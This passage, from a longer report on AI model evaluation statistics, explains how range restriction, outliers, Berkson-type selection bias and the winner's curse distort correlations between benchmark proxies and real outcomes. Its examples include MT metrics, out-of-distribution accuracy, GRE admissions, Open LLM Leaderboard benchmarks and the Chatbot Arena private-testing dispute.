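| English–Kazakh | 11, 9 | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
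| English–Kazakh | 11, 9 | ESIM | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| English–German | 22, 20 | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–German | 22, 20 | ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| English–German | 22, 20 | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Gujarati–English | 11, 10 | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |

The drop in BLEU's correlation with human ratings on English–Kazakh could be due entirely to a loss of spread. If removing the two outliers cut the standard deviation of the human ratings to 44% of its former value, the range-restriction formula would lower BLEU's correlation from 0.85 to 0.58 and ESIM's from 0.98 to 0.91, close to ESIM's actual 0.90 without the outliers. So the linear relationship between BLEU and human ratings may be the same among the nine remaining systems as among all 11. The estimate is also very imprecise with only nine systems, and 0.58 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.1 to 0.9.

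On English–German, YiSi-2 gave a low score to one terrible system, but its scores for the 20 systems that were not outliers had no relation to human ratings. A loss of spread can't plausibly explain that lack of relation. The outliers also made good and mediocre metrics look alike. The correlations for BLEU and ESIM differed by 0.02 with all 22 systems and by 0.12 without the outliers. Mathur and colleagues repeatedly drew ten of the 22 systems at random, and every metric in that comparison had a correlation above 0.97 whenever the sample included the worst system.

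Deleting outliers can hide a metric's real mistakes. For Gujarati–English, most metrics scored the weak system too high, so removing it raised their correlations. A weak system should stay in the comparison if the metric will be used to catch broken systems, but it should not decide the result if the metric will be used to choose between competent ones.

Researchers mostly use metrics to decide which of two similar systems is better, and high correlations are little help with that. Mathur and colleagues found that when one system led another by one or two BLEU points, the size of gain that most published work reported, human raters judged it a real improvement only about half the time. They recommended checking how often a metric gives the better of two systems the higher score. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) applied this check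 to 1,324 pairs of systems, with both systems in a pair drawn from the same year and language pair. BLEU scored the worse system higher in 14% of the pairs, and BERTScore, a newer metric, did so in 10%. Noise in the human ratings explained very little of this error.

Counting correctly ordered pairs limits an outlier's effect. Among 11 systems, one terrible system adds ten easy pairs out of 55, however bad it is. But the count still depends on the mix of systems. In the two-size example, the proxy would order about 76% of all pairs correctly, but that figure averages 97% for one kind of comparison and 56% for the other.

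### Sets too uniform to show a trade-off

A set of models can also be unrepresentative because its members are too similar. Researchers in computer vision often use *in-distribution accuracy*, measured on data like the training data, as a proxy for *out-of-distribution accuracy*, measured on data that differ systematically from the training data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reported strong correlations between the two for a wide range of models, on standard image collections, satellite images and wildlife photographs. It also reported weaker correlations in some cases, including Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, so developers cannot always expect improvements in in-distribution accuracy to carry over.

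Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, studied Camelyon17. They started from ten copies of a neural network that differed only in their pretraining seed, and retrained the last layer of each with ten further seeds for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Among classifiers built on the same pretrained network, those with higher in-distribution accuracy nearly always had lower out-of-distribution accuracy.

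In-distribution accuracy varied little, so the pattern was hard to see. Teney and colleagues therefore trained another 24,000 classifiers with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features of the images. These covered a much wider range of accuracy. Out-of-distribution accuracy first rose with in-distribution accuracy and then fell.

A model can do better in-distribution but worse out-of-distribution because some features help on one kind of data and mislead on the other. In the *waterbirds* dataset, the link between type of bird and type of background reverses between training and test images, so a classifier that relies on the background does better in-distribution and worse out-of-distribution. Teney and colleagues proved for a simple linear model that adding one such feature can reduce in-distribution error while increasing out-of-distribution error.

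The trade-off on Camelyon17 disappeared when the plot included only classifiers trained for ten passes over the data and pooled all ten pretrained networks. The points formed a vertical line because in-distribution accuracy hardly varied, and differences between the networks hid the pattern within each one.

Choosing models by in-distribution accuracy has the same effect. If researchers discard every model below the maximum, the remaining models form what Teney and colleagues call a "thin vertical slice" of the plot. This is range restriction with *u* close to zero, and it hides negative correlations as well as positive ones. One benchmark study they criticize tuned all its models for in-distribution accuracy, so every method scored 98% to 99% on that measure, and the study reported no correlation with out-of-distribution accuracy. It may not have kept the models that did best out of distribution.

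Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns, to different extents, on four of five further datasets. The trade-off was clear on the waterbirds dataset and in classifying research abstracts from different periods. In classifying toxic comments, it was pronounced when they fine-tuned the whole model but minimal when they trained only the last layer. On yearbook portraits, the correlation was mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models. On the fifth dataset, which involved predicting hospital readmissions, the two accuracies mostly rose together.

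These results show that a proxy can fail among the top-scoring models without anyone noticing, but they don't show how often this happens, which Teney and colleagues say is hard to estimate. The clearest Camelyon17 pattern also depends on classifiers that a developer would not normally train, and both accuracies were measured on test data rather than in real use.

Other studies support this, with some limits. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) assembled a set of correctly labelled images on which accuracy fell by about 20% as accuracy on the standard test rose from 60% to 80%. But it selected the images for this property, so the result shows only that such data exist. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) showed in theory and in experiments that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can turn the correlation negative. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared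 models trained in many different ways and found a similar rise and fall, though the outcome it measured was how well models detect unfamiliar inputs, not how accurately they classify them.

### Checking what drives a correlation

The most direct check on a mixed set is to calculate the correlation within each size, model family and period of release. When the groups are too small for that, the developer can subtract each group's average from its members' proxy scores and outcomes, then correlate the differences. In the two-size example, this gives 0.20. If the developer is choosing between a small and a large model, however, the comparison across sizes is the relevant one, and the within-size correlation would understate the proxy's usefulness.

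Two benchmarks can correlate because newer models tend to beat older ones on most measures. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes rank correlations between 15 benchmarks, calculated using the models each pair has in common. Some pairs may share only five models, which is far too few to split by release date.

Resampling does not remove this kind of inflation. Desai and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole model families, which properly accounts for the similarity of models within a family. But the resampled sets have much the same mix of sizes as the original, so the intervals are for the pooled correlation rather than the correlation among models of the same size.

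The developer can check for outliers by leaving out one system at a time and recalculating the correlation. In the example with ten ordinary systems and one that is five standard deviations worse, the correlation drops from 0.69 to 0 when the weak system is removed. This check can miss two weak systems, because either one keeps the correlation high while the other is out. It also misses the problem in the two-size example, where removing any single model changes almost nothing. Leaving out pairs and whole groups as well helps catch these cases.

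Looking for systems many standard deviations from the average is less reliable, because outliers inflate the standard deviation. Two equally bad systems among 11 can never be more than 2.1 standard deviations below the average, however bad they are. Mathur and colleagues instead took each system's distance from the median human rating, divided it by 1.483 times the median of all such distances, and flagged any system with a result above 2.5. They applied the rule only to human ratings, so that an error in a metric wouldn't cause a system to be flagged.

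A scatter plot is still needed alongside these checks, because very different patterns can have the same correlation. Colouring the points by size, family and date shows whether the slope exists within groups or only between them, and a weak system or a bend at the top is usually easy to see. Small trade-offs are easier to miss. Teney and colleagues had to plot each pretrained network separately and enlarge the crowded part of the plot to see the trade-offs in their data.

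## How selecting on more than the proxy can reverse the correlation

Developers rarely release a model on its test scores alone. Often colleagues have also tried it for a week, and developers may still release a checkpoint with a mediocre score if those colleagues liked it. Selecting on both the score and their opinion can turn a positive correlation between proxy and outcome into a negative one among the released systems. Selecting on the proxy alone can't do that unless outcomes get worse at high scores.

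Suppose a developer has 200 checkpoints. Half have a good proxy score, half do well in staff trials, and the two results are unrelated. Then 50 checkpoints are good on both, 50 only on the proxy, 50 only in the trials, and 50 on neither. The developer rejects the last 50. Half of the remaining checkpoints with a good proxy score did well in the trials, but all of those with a poor proxy score did, because the developer rejected any that were poor on both. If staff trials predict success in real use, the remaining checkpoints with poor proxy scores will have better outcomes on average than those with good ones.

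This is *Berkson-type bias*, a change in the association between two qualities that comes from selecting on something that depends on both. Joseph Berkson described it for hospital patients in 1946. *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2018) retells his example, which involved diabetes and inflammation of the gallbladder. Even if the two diseases are independent in the general population, they may be associated among patients because both can put a person in hospital. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes the simplest case, in which either disease is enough for admission and finding one in a patient makes the other less likely.

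The bias can also be zero or positive. For two independent yes-or-no qualities, Nguyen and colleagues show that its sign depends on how the chance of selection varies across the four combinations. The bias is negative if the chance for cases with both qualities times the chance for cases with neither is smaller than the product of the chances for the two kinds of case with only one. It is zero if the two products are equal, and positive if the first is larger. For example, if a checkpoint that is good on both measures has a 90% chance of release, one that is good on either alone has 50%, and one that is good on neither has 5%, then 0.90 × 0.05 is smaller than 0.50 × 0.50 and the bias is negative. With chances of 80%, 20% and 5%, the products are equal and there is no bias. With 60%, 5% and 1%, a checkpoint practically needs both strengths to be released, and the bias is positive.

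So selection creates a negative bias only when one strength can make up for the lack of another. Separate hurdles don't allow this. The 19-case Copilot test was a separate hurdle, but in the later stages of that project, an impressive week of internal use could have made up for a middling benchmark score.

### The formula for indirect selection

Let *z* be whatever the developer selects on, such as a total of the proxy score and the staff rating. Let *x* be the proxy and *y* the outcome, with all three measured in standard deviations of the candidate population. Assume that *x* and *y* are each linearly related to *z*, with the same scatter at every value of *z*. Let *k* be the share of *z*'s variance that selection removes, so *k* = 1 − *u*², with *u* calculated for *z*.

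The covariance of *x* and *y* has two parts. One part, ρ<sub>xz</sub>ρ<sub>yz</sub>, exists because both move with *z*. The rest, ρ<sub>xy</sub> − ρ<sub>xz</sub>ρ<sub>yz</sub>, is what they share apart from *z*. Selection shrinks the part that runs through *z* to 1 − *k* of its size and leaves the rest alone, so the covariance among the selected systems is

$$\rho_{xy} - k\,\rho_{xz}\,\rho_{yz}$$

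By the same reasoning, the variance of *x* falls to 1 − *k*ρ<sub>xz</sub>² and that of *y* to 1 − *k*ρ<sub>yz</sub>². The correlation is therefore

$$r = \frac{\rho_{xy} - k\,\rho_{xz}\,\rho_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-k\rho_{xz}^2)(1-k\rho_{yz}^2)}}$$

If *z* is the proxy itself, this reduces to the formula for direct selection.

*Indirect Selection*, a companion chapter to *Direct Selection*, simulates a case in which *x* and *y* correlate at 0.50 with each other and at 0.80 with *z*. Keeping only people who score above −0.5 on *z* lowers the correlation between *x* and *y* to 0.25, which matches the formula's result. In another simulation with the same cutoff, *z* is related to *y* only through *x*, and the correlation falls only to 0.42.

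No amount of selection can reverse the sign in the second case. If *z* is related to the outcome only through the proxy, ρ<sub>yz</sub> equals ρ<sub>xy</sub>ρ<sub>xz</sub>, and the covariance becomes ρ<sub>xy</sub>(1 − *k*ρ<sub>xz</sub>²), which has the same sign as before. A reversal is possible only if the decision uses information about the outcome that the proxy lacks, and staff trials are worth running because they provide such information.

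Starting from a positive correlation, then, there are three possibilities:

- The correlation usually shrinks when *z* has a moderate positive relation to both measures. In the college admissions data, the quantitative SAT and the ACT correlate at 0.61 among all test-takers and at 0.49 among those with more than 600 on the verbal SAT.
- It turns negative when *k*ρ<sub>xz</sub>ρ<sub>yz</sub> is larger than ρ<sub>xy</sub>.
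- It rises when *z* is related to the proxy and the outcome with opposite signs.

Selection can also raise the correlation. Suppose the proxy rewards long answers but users dislike them, so that brevity correlates at −0.50 with the proxy and +0.50 with the outcome, while proxy and outcome correlate at 0.30. If the developer keeps the 10% of checkpoints with the shortest answers, the correlation between proxy and outcome rises to 0.64, because selection removes most of the variation in length that had weakened it. A smaller rise is possible when *z* is related to the proxy but not to the outcome, because selection then removes variation in the proxy that did not help predict the outcome.

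### A release decision that adds two signals

In the extreme case, the staff trial measures the outcome exactly. Suppose the developer adds the trial result to the proxy score with equal weight and keeps the top 10% of checkpoints by the total. For a normal distribution, *k* is about 0.83. When two standardized measures correlate at ρ, each correlates with their sum at √((1 + ρ)/2). If the true correlation is 0.30, the square of each measure's correlation with the sum is 0.65. Among the finalists, the covariance is therefore 0.30 − 0.83 × 0.65, or −0.24, and each measure's variance is 1 − 0.54, or 0.46. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of −0.52.

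The table shows the correlation between proxy and outcome under this rule, for different shares kept.

| Share kept | *k* | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.30 | ρ = 0.50 | ρ = 0.70 | ρ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 95% | 0.19 | −0.11 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Top 50% | 0.64 | −0.47 | −0.19 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Top 25% | 0.76 | −0.61 | −0.38 | −0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Top 10% | 0.83 | −0.71 | −0.52 | −0.33 | −0.02 | 0.53 |
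| Top 1% | 0.90 | −0.82 | −0.70 | −0.55 | −0.29 | 0.30 |

When the developer keeps the top 10%, any true correlation below about 0.71 becomes negative in the selected group. This includes the running example's correlation of 0.70. Selecting on the proxy alone would have reduced it only to 0.37.

Real staff trials are less accurate. Suppose their ratings correlate at 0.80 with the outcome, and are related to the proxy only because both track the outcome. The developer again adds the two with equal weight and keeps the top 10%. Among these finalists, a true correlation of 0.70 falls to 0.20, and one of 0.30 falls to −0.29. A proxy unrelated to the outcome would have a correlation of about −0.51, and a proxy with a true correlation of 0.57 would appear unrelated to it.

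The negative correlation is real among the finalists, so someone who knew only their proxy scores should predict a better outcome for the finalist with the lower score. But that is no reason to train the next model to score lower. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) makes the same distinction, noting that such correlations are useful for prediction but don't show that one trait affects the other.

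Whether the correlation reverses depends on how much weight the decision gives the proxy. Suppose the developer combines the two signals in the way that best predicts the outcome. The prediction error must then be uncorrelated with the proxy, since otherwise a different weight would have predicted better. So ρ<sub>xy</sub> equals ρ<sub>xz</sub>ρ<sub>yz</sub>, and the covariance among the finalists is (1 − *k*)ρ<sub>xy</sub>, which is small but still positive. For the proxy with a true correlation of 0.30, the best combination gives the staff rating almost seven times as much weight, and the correlation among finalists is 0.08 rather than −0.29. Under this linear model, a reversal therefore requires a decision that gives the proxy more weight than the best combination does, which is an easy mistake to make when a weak proxy produces precise-looking numbers.

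Noise in the release decision makes the process worse at picking models, but it also makes a reversal less likely. A release may depend on the launch date, a bug in the serving software or who attended the meeting. If these things are unrelated to both proxy and outcome, they weaken the relation of *z* to each, so selecting on *z* subtracts less from their covariance. In the earlier example, selecting on the equal-weight total turned a correlation of 0.30 into −0.52. If noise accounts for a fifth of the variance in that decision, the correlation among finalists is −0.23. If it accounts for half, the correlation is +0.04.

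### The precedent in graduate admissions

Psychologists ran into this problem in graduate admissions. American graduate schools select applicants partly by their scores on the GRE, a standardized test, and by 1975 researchers had found that the scores hardly correlated with how well admitted students did later. At least one researcher proposed dropping the test. That year the psychologist Robyn Dawes replied in *Science*, in "Graduate Admission Variables and Future Success", that variables used for admission "must have low correlations" with the later success of those admitted.

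Khan (2017) summarizes the argument in *GRE utility for graduate school and conditioning on the dependent variable*. A few leading departments can insist on both high GRE scores and high grades, so their students vary little on either. Most departments can't, so they admit some applicants with strong scores and weaker grades, and others with the reverse. They admit hardly anyone with both low scores and low grades. Scores and grades are therefore negatively correlated among admitted students, even if they are unrelated or positively correlated among applicants.

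A standard formula shows why this limits each predictor. If two predictors correlate at *r* with each other and both have the same correlation with success, that correlation cannot exceed √((1 + *r*)/2). The limit is 0.71 when *r* is 0 and 0.50 when *r* is −0.5, even if scores and grades together determine success completely. The word "must" is a little strong, since the size of the effect depends on how negative *r* becomes, but Dawes was right that a low correlation among admitted students is poor evidence against the test.

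Later simulations show how much the correlation depends on the admission rule. Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, simulated applicants with two independent traits, each explaining a quarter of the variance in performance, and admitted the best 23%. The linear formula predicts that each trait's correlation with performance would drop from 0.50 to roughly 0.2 if the committee correctly weighed the traits equally. Small found that committees with the wrong weights could also produce spuriously low or even negative correlations, which fits the algebra above.

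In *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests*, Huber, Cohen and Staub (2022) simulated ten million applicants. Each applicant had four qualities, all necessary for finishing a degree, and four predictors, including a test. When committees admitted the top 10% by the sum of the predictors, a worthless test had a strong negative correlation with completion. A valid test kept a positive correlation when it had the same weight as the other predictors, but the correlation dropped to 0.09 when the test had 30% more weight.

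In another of their simulations, the test was valid and overlapped with the other predictors, but its correlation with completion among those admitted was only 0.003. Those admitted still covered nearly 80% of the range of test scores, so a check for range restriction would have found little wrong. Yet dropping the test from the admission rule lowered the completion rate from 62.8% to 60.8%. A developer who discards a proxy because it shows no correlation with outcomes among released models could make the same mistake.

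Huber and colleagues studied 540 players from the 2018 NBA season, whose heights ranged from 5 feet 9 inches to 7 feet 3 inches. They found no significant correlation between height and either points scored or a general measure of a player's contribution, even among players in the same position. Height is still useful in basketball, but a short player reaches the NBA only by being exceptional at something else.

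They infer from this that a correlation of zero among those admitted is evidence that the test is valid, because a worthless test should show a negative correlation if the committee trades predictors off against one another. They maintain this holds even when only 5% of applicants are rejected everywhere.

The same logic applies to release decisions, but using it requires far more data than developers have. Under the staff-trial assumptions above, a worthless proxy would have an expected correlation of −0.51 among the top 10%. With 20 independent finalists, an observed correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.44, which just excludes −0.51. With eight, the number of versions Meta put through public trials, the interval is ±0.70 and excludes very little. When only 5% of candidates drop out, the expected correlation for a worthless proxy is no stronger than −0.11 in the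 two-signal model, and a study would need about 700 systems to detect it reliably. The effect looks larger in the simulations partly because they correlate each test percentile with the average completion rate at that percentile, which removes most of the individual scatter.

The inference also fails if the developer gave the proxy no weight, or if the other signals were worthless too. Huber and colleagues warn that pooling degree programmes with different resources could hide the negative correlation of a worthless test. Mixing model sizes can similarly create a positive correlation.

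Dawes thought a school could be sure how valid its admission variables were only if it admitted some applicants without regard to them, preferably at random. Following up rejected applicants would not work, because rejection itself changes a person's career. Developers can still put a rejected checkpoint through a trial, because it stays the same after rejection.

### Two benchmarks that trade places

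One example of a correlation changing sign among AI systems comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which the company Hugging Face ranked openly available models by six benchmarks. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) examined how strongly these benchmarks correlate. One pair is MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning about written stories.

Across all 4,576 models, MATH and MuSR have a rank correlation of about +0.5. Among the 188 models with publicly available scores for each subtask, the correlation is −0.64 (95% confidence interval −0.71 to −0.54). This pair is the most extreme case. All 15 pairs of benchmarks correlate positively on the full leaderboard, but six have significantly negative correlations among the 188.

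Sha and Zhao call this a Simpson's paradox, in which the mix of model sizes produces the positive correlation on the full leaderboard. The smaller set does consist mostly of large models, with at least 161 of the 188 having 14 billion parameters or more.

But their own figures don't support size as the main explanation.

| Set of models | Correlation | After controlling for size |
|---|---|---|
| Full leaderboard | about +0.5 | +0.32 |
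| 188 models with subtask scores | −0.635 | −0.625 |

The correlation still has opposite signs in the two sets when size is held constant, so size does not explain the change of sign. Size accounts for some of the positive correlation on the full leaderboard and almost none of the negative correlation in the set of 188. Sha and Zhao also report that the correlation was positive in each of seven subpopulations of the leaderboard, some of which they had defined by size. The particular models in the set of 188 must therefore matter, and Sha and Zhao suggest additional effects of selection or training style.

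Berkson-type bias is one possible explanation for the negative correlation. The 188 models over-represent well-known ones, and a model may become well known by being very good at mathematics or very good at something else. We can roughly test how large this effect could be by assuming that the set is exactly the 188 models with the highest sum of the two scores. That is about 4% of the leaderboard, so *k* is 0.87. Under the normal model, a correlation of +0.5 would then become about −0.43, and the size-controlled correlation of +0.32 would become about −0.59. Selection of this kind could therefore produce a large negative correlation, although even this extreme version gives a weaker one than the raw −0.64.

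There is no evidence, however, that the models were selected this way. Their common feature is that their subtask scores were available. Some developers may also have concentrated on mathematics at the expense of other kinds of reasoning, which would produce the trade-off without any selection on the scores. Many of the models are probably variants of one another. In the wider collection that Sha and Zhao studied, more than 8,400 evaluations came from about 700 model families, so the confidence interval is likely too narrow if it treats every model as independent. The result shows that the correlation depends on the set of models, but it doesn't prove Berkson-type bias.

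It also makes some of their practical advice doubtful. They tell developers choosing among models of 14 to 35 billion parameters to expect MATH and MuSR scores to be negatively correlated, because the correlation was −0.68 among the 111 models of that size in the smaller set. A developer whose candidates resemble the rest of the leaderboard has more reason to expect a positive correlation.

Their point about averages is safer. They prove that when two scores correlate at −0.64, no weighted sum of them with positive weights can correlate above 0.42 with both. The same square-root formula set the limit for GRE scores and grades. A combined ranking of those 188 models is therefore a poor guide to at least one of the two abilities, whatever the cause of the negative correlation.

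MATH and MuSR are both proxies, so neither correlation shows whether a high score on either benchmark leads to better results in real use. To detect Berkson-type bias between a proxy and an outcome, a developer would need outcomes for some rejected systems, or at least a record of the other factors in the release decision.

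## How picking the best score overstates it

When a developer picks the checkpoint with the highest benchmark score, that score is usually too high. Some checkpoints happen to get questions that suit them, and the top scorer has usually had more of this luck than the rest. This upward bias is called the *winner's curse*. The same luck makes the top checkpoints' scores a worse guide to their real outcomes than their scores on a new test would be.

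### True quality and noise

A checkpoint's measured score *x* is its true quality *t* plus noise *e*. True quality is the average score the checkpoint would get over an endless supply of similar questions. If *t* and *e* are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the measured scores, σ<sub>x</sub>². Reliability, *R*, is the share of σ<sub>x</sub>² that comes from true quality.

Under the normal model, a checkpoint that scores *d* points above average has an expected true quality only *Rd* points above average. The other (1 − *R*)*d* points are luck. The more candidates there are, the further out the top score lies. Let κ<sub>K</sub> be the expected maximum of *K* independent standard normal values, which is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.25 for 50. The winner's expected score is then κ<sub>K</sub>σ<sub>x</sub> above average, and the expected overstatement is

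$$(1-R)\,\sigma_x\,\kappa_K$$

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same expression for systems that repeatedly test changes to themselves, plus a term that is zero when the test items are fresh.

Suppose a developer tests 16 checkpoints on 500 questions each. Their true accuracies lie around 70%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 2 points. The measured scores have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so their standard deviation is 2.24 points and their reliability, the share of variance due to true differences, is 0.2. The highest of 16 normally distributed scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner should score about 1.77 × 2.24 = 4.0 points above average. Its true accuracy should be about a fifth of that, 0.8 points, above average.

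The table gives the expected figures, in points, for other numbers of candidates.

| Candidates | Winner's measured lead over the average | True lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 200 | 6.1 | 1.2 | 4.9 |

Testing more candidates yields a better winner, but here the overstatement grows four times as fast as the real gain. The best of the 16 checkpoints has an expected true lead of 1.77 points over the average, more than twice that of the checkpoint with the highest score. With 5,000 questions instead of 500, the noise would fall to about 0.63 points, and the winner would appear 2.1 points better than average when it was really 1.5 points better.

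*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares two equally good systems, one of which gets more attempts. Choosing and scoring that system's best attempt on the same data overstated its score by 1.5 points with three attempts and by 4.0 points with 50. Both figures closely fit the formula if the noise is about 1.8 points, since κ is 0.85 for three attempts and 2.25 for 50.

Live trials have the same problem when a developer picks the best result. Suppose 20 Copilot candidates were equally good, and each trial had the ±7.41-point margin that Gong and colleagues reported for the final configuration. The one with the highest score would still appear to raise accepted suggestions by about 7 points more than the average candidate.

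Shipping a candidate only if it beats the current model can make the bias worse, especially when most candidates are bad. If a single checkpoint is really 2 points worse than the current model and the comparison has 2 points of noise, the checkpoint wins about 16% of the time. By the calculation in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, its score in those cases is about 3 points too high on average, so it appears to be about 1 point better than the current model.

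### Errors that all checkpoints share

The example assumed that each checkpoint got its own 500 questions, but in practice all 16 usually answer the same ones. Noise can help a checkpoint win, or widen the winner's lead over the average, only if it differs between checkpoints. An easy set of questions does neither, because it raises every score.

If half of the noise variance is common to all the checkpoints, only the other 2 of the 4 units contribute to differences between their scores. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of 1.73 points, and reliability rises to one third. The winner scores 3.1 points above average but is really 1.0 point better, so the overstatement falls from 3.2 to 2.0 points. Checkpoints from one training run tend to get the same questions right, so the common part could be more than half.

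A developer who ignores the error that checkpoints share can get an impossible result. The scores in this example have a variance of 3, so subtracting the full sampling variance of 4 would leave a variance of −1 for true quality. The right amount to subtract is the 2 units that differ between checkpoints. The shared part matters again when the developer compares the winner with a model that someone else tested on different questions.

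Consistent model errors, as well as noise, can cause a winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a simple model predicts past outcomes very accurately on average, yet the option it ranks highest achieves nothing. The model is wrong about a small part of the range, and its highest prediction falls in that part. Using one part of the data to select and another to evaluate doesn't remove the error. A reward model that overrates some unusual kind of answer would pose the same problem, because it would overrate that kind of answer on new prompts too. The formula above covers only errors that change from one test to the next.

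### Selection-time scores and fresh scores

In the running example, the proxy correlates with the outcome at 0.70 across all 200 checkpoints, and the finalists are the 10% with the highest proxy scores. If the proxy has a reliability of 0.8 and the developer retests the finalists on new questions of the same kind, their average score drops from 1.76 to 1.40 standard deviations above the average of all candidates. Their first scores were high partly because of luck, which averages zero on the retest, so the drop doesn't mean the checkpoints have become worse.

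The fresh scores also correlate better with outcomes. The formula for indirect selection gives their correlation, with the selection-time score as *z* and the fresh score as *x*. The two scores correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.70 each with the outcome, and selection removes 83% of the variance of *z*. Among the finalists, the covariance of fresh score and outcome is 0.70 − 0.83 × 0.8 × 0.70, or about 0.235. The variances are 0.47 for the fresh score and 0.59 for the outcome, so the correlation is about 0.45.

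| Correlation with the outcome | All 200 checkpoints | Top 10% by selection-time score |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-time score | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Fresh score | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| True quality, without noise | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Berkson-type bias explains the difference between the first two rows. A weaker checkpoint needs more luck to pass the cutoff, so quality and luck correlate at −0.63 among the finalists, even though they are unrelated among all 200 checkpoints. The selection-time score is the sum of quality and luck, so this negative correlation hides some of the real differences between finalists. On a fresh test, luck is again unrelated to quality, and the scores reflect more of those differences.

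The gap widens as reliability falls. If the proxy had a reliability of 0.5 and true quality still correlated with the outcome at 0.78, then among the finalists the score used to select them would correlate with the outcome at 0.26, and a fresh score at 0.42. Two studies could therefore report different correlations for the same finalists only because one used the scores that selected them and the other reran the benchmark.

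Noise can also raise a correlation if the proxy and the outcome share it. This can happen when one language model grades both the offline test and the conversations from real use. Suppose that true quality on the test and true success in use correlate at 0.50, and that both measures have a reliability of 0.8. With independent noise, the measured correlation would be 0.40. But suppose half of the noise in each measure comes from a bias in the judge, such as giving long answers higher scores regardless of quality. That bias accounts for 10% of the variance of each measure and adds 0.10 to their correlation, which becomes 0.50. If all the noise came from this bias, the measured correlation would be 0.60, which is higher than the true correlation of 0.50.

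A fresh test doesn't help if the same judge grades it, because the judge's bias stays the same. Repeating the test would even make the scores look more reliable than they are, because repeated grading by the same judge can't distinguish a stable bias toward long answers from real quality. The Copilot comparison avoids this problem because its outcomes came from programmers, not from a language model.

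### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

In 2025, the winner's curse became the subject of a public dispute over Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, converts the votes into ratings. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of their decided comparisons.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some developers had privately tested many variants on Chatbot Arena and published only the one they preferred. The researchers identified private variants by asking the anonymous models who had trained them. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and according to the paper's conference abstract, the one model it made public entered the leaderboard in second place. Several of the researchers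 work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of other developers' private variants, so they simulated the benefit of choosing the best. Their article's summary of findings puts the gain at about 100 points for ten variants, but the revised text puts it at about 50 points for 20. The first figure is apparently left over from an earlier version. The estimated gain depends heavily on the assumed spread of the variants' scores. For the best of ten to be 100 points above average, the scores need a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires only about 27.

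LMArena's operators made this objection to the original simulation. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they say that the variance was an arbitrary choice and that their own analysis found a boost of only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixed up real differences between variants with noise in the votes. They argue that part of a benchmark's purpose is to find the variant that users really prefer.

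The formula for the overstatement separates real differences between variants from noise. Singh and colleagues estimate in an appendix that a rating based on 3,000 votes has noise of about 6.3 points. The highest-rated of 50 identical variants should therefore come out 6.3 × 2.25, or 14, points too high. (They give 17.7 because they use an approximation that is too high for small numbers of variants.) If the variants' true ratings instead have a standard deviation of 20 points, the winner looks about 47 points better than average, of which 43 points are real and only 4 are overstatement. Singh and colleagues call the whole lead a bias. The operators are right that it is not, at least if "better" means that Arena users prefer the model. Neither simulation addresses whether the model is also better for other uses.

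Their argument doesn't answer the complaint about fairness. If two developers have equally good sets of variants, but one can test 50 while the other submits one at random, the first will usually rank higher. The leaderboard may then correctly show which published model users prefer but be a poor guide to which developer builds better models. LMArena says any developer may submit as many variants as its capacity allows.

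Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the live site. They submitted the same checkpoint of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, twice under different names. One copy was rated 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B that had done about equally well on internal tests. These were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

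LMArena replied, correctly, that the gap between the identical checkpoints is ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlap. Each interval extends about 20 points either way, and if these are 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a developer can exploit this noise by submitting the same model twice and keeping the better score, which would add about 6 points on average. The 38-point gap between the two 32B variants would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so at least part of it is probably real.

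Continued voting reduces the overstatement, as the operators point out. They also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, they would label its model's rating "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. How much the fresh votes help depends on whether the rating still includes the old ones. If it pools 3,000 votes cast before the variant was chosen with 2,000 cast after, 60% of the original overstatement remains. A rating based only on the fresh votes would have none of it.

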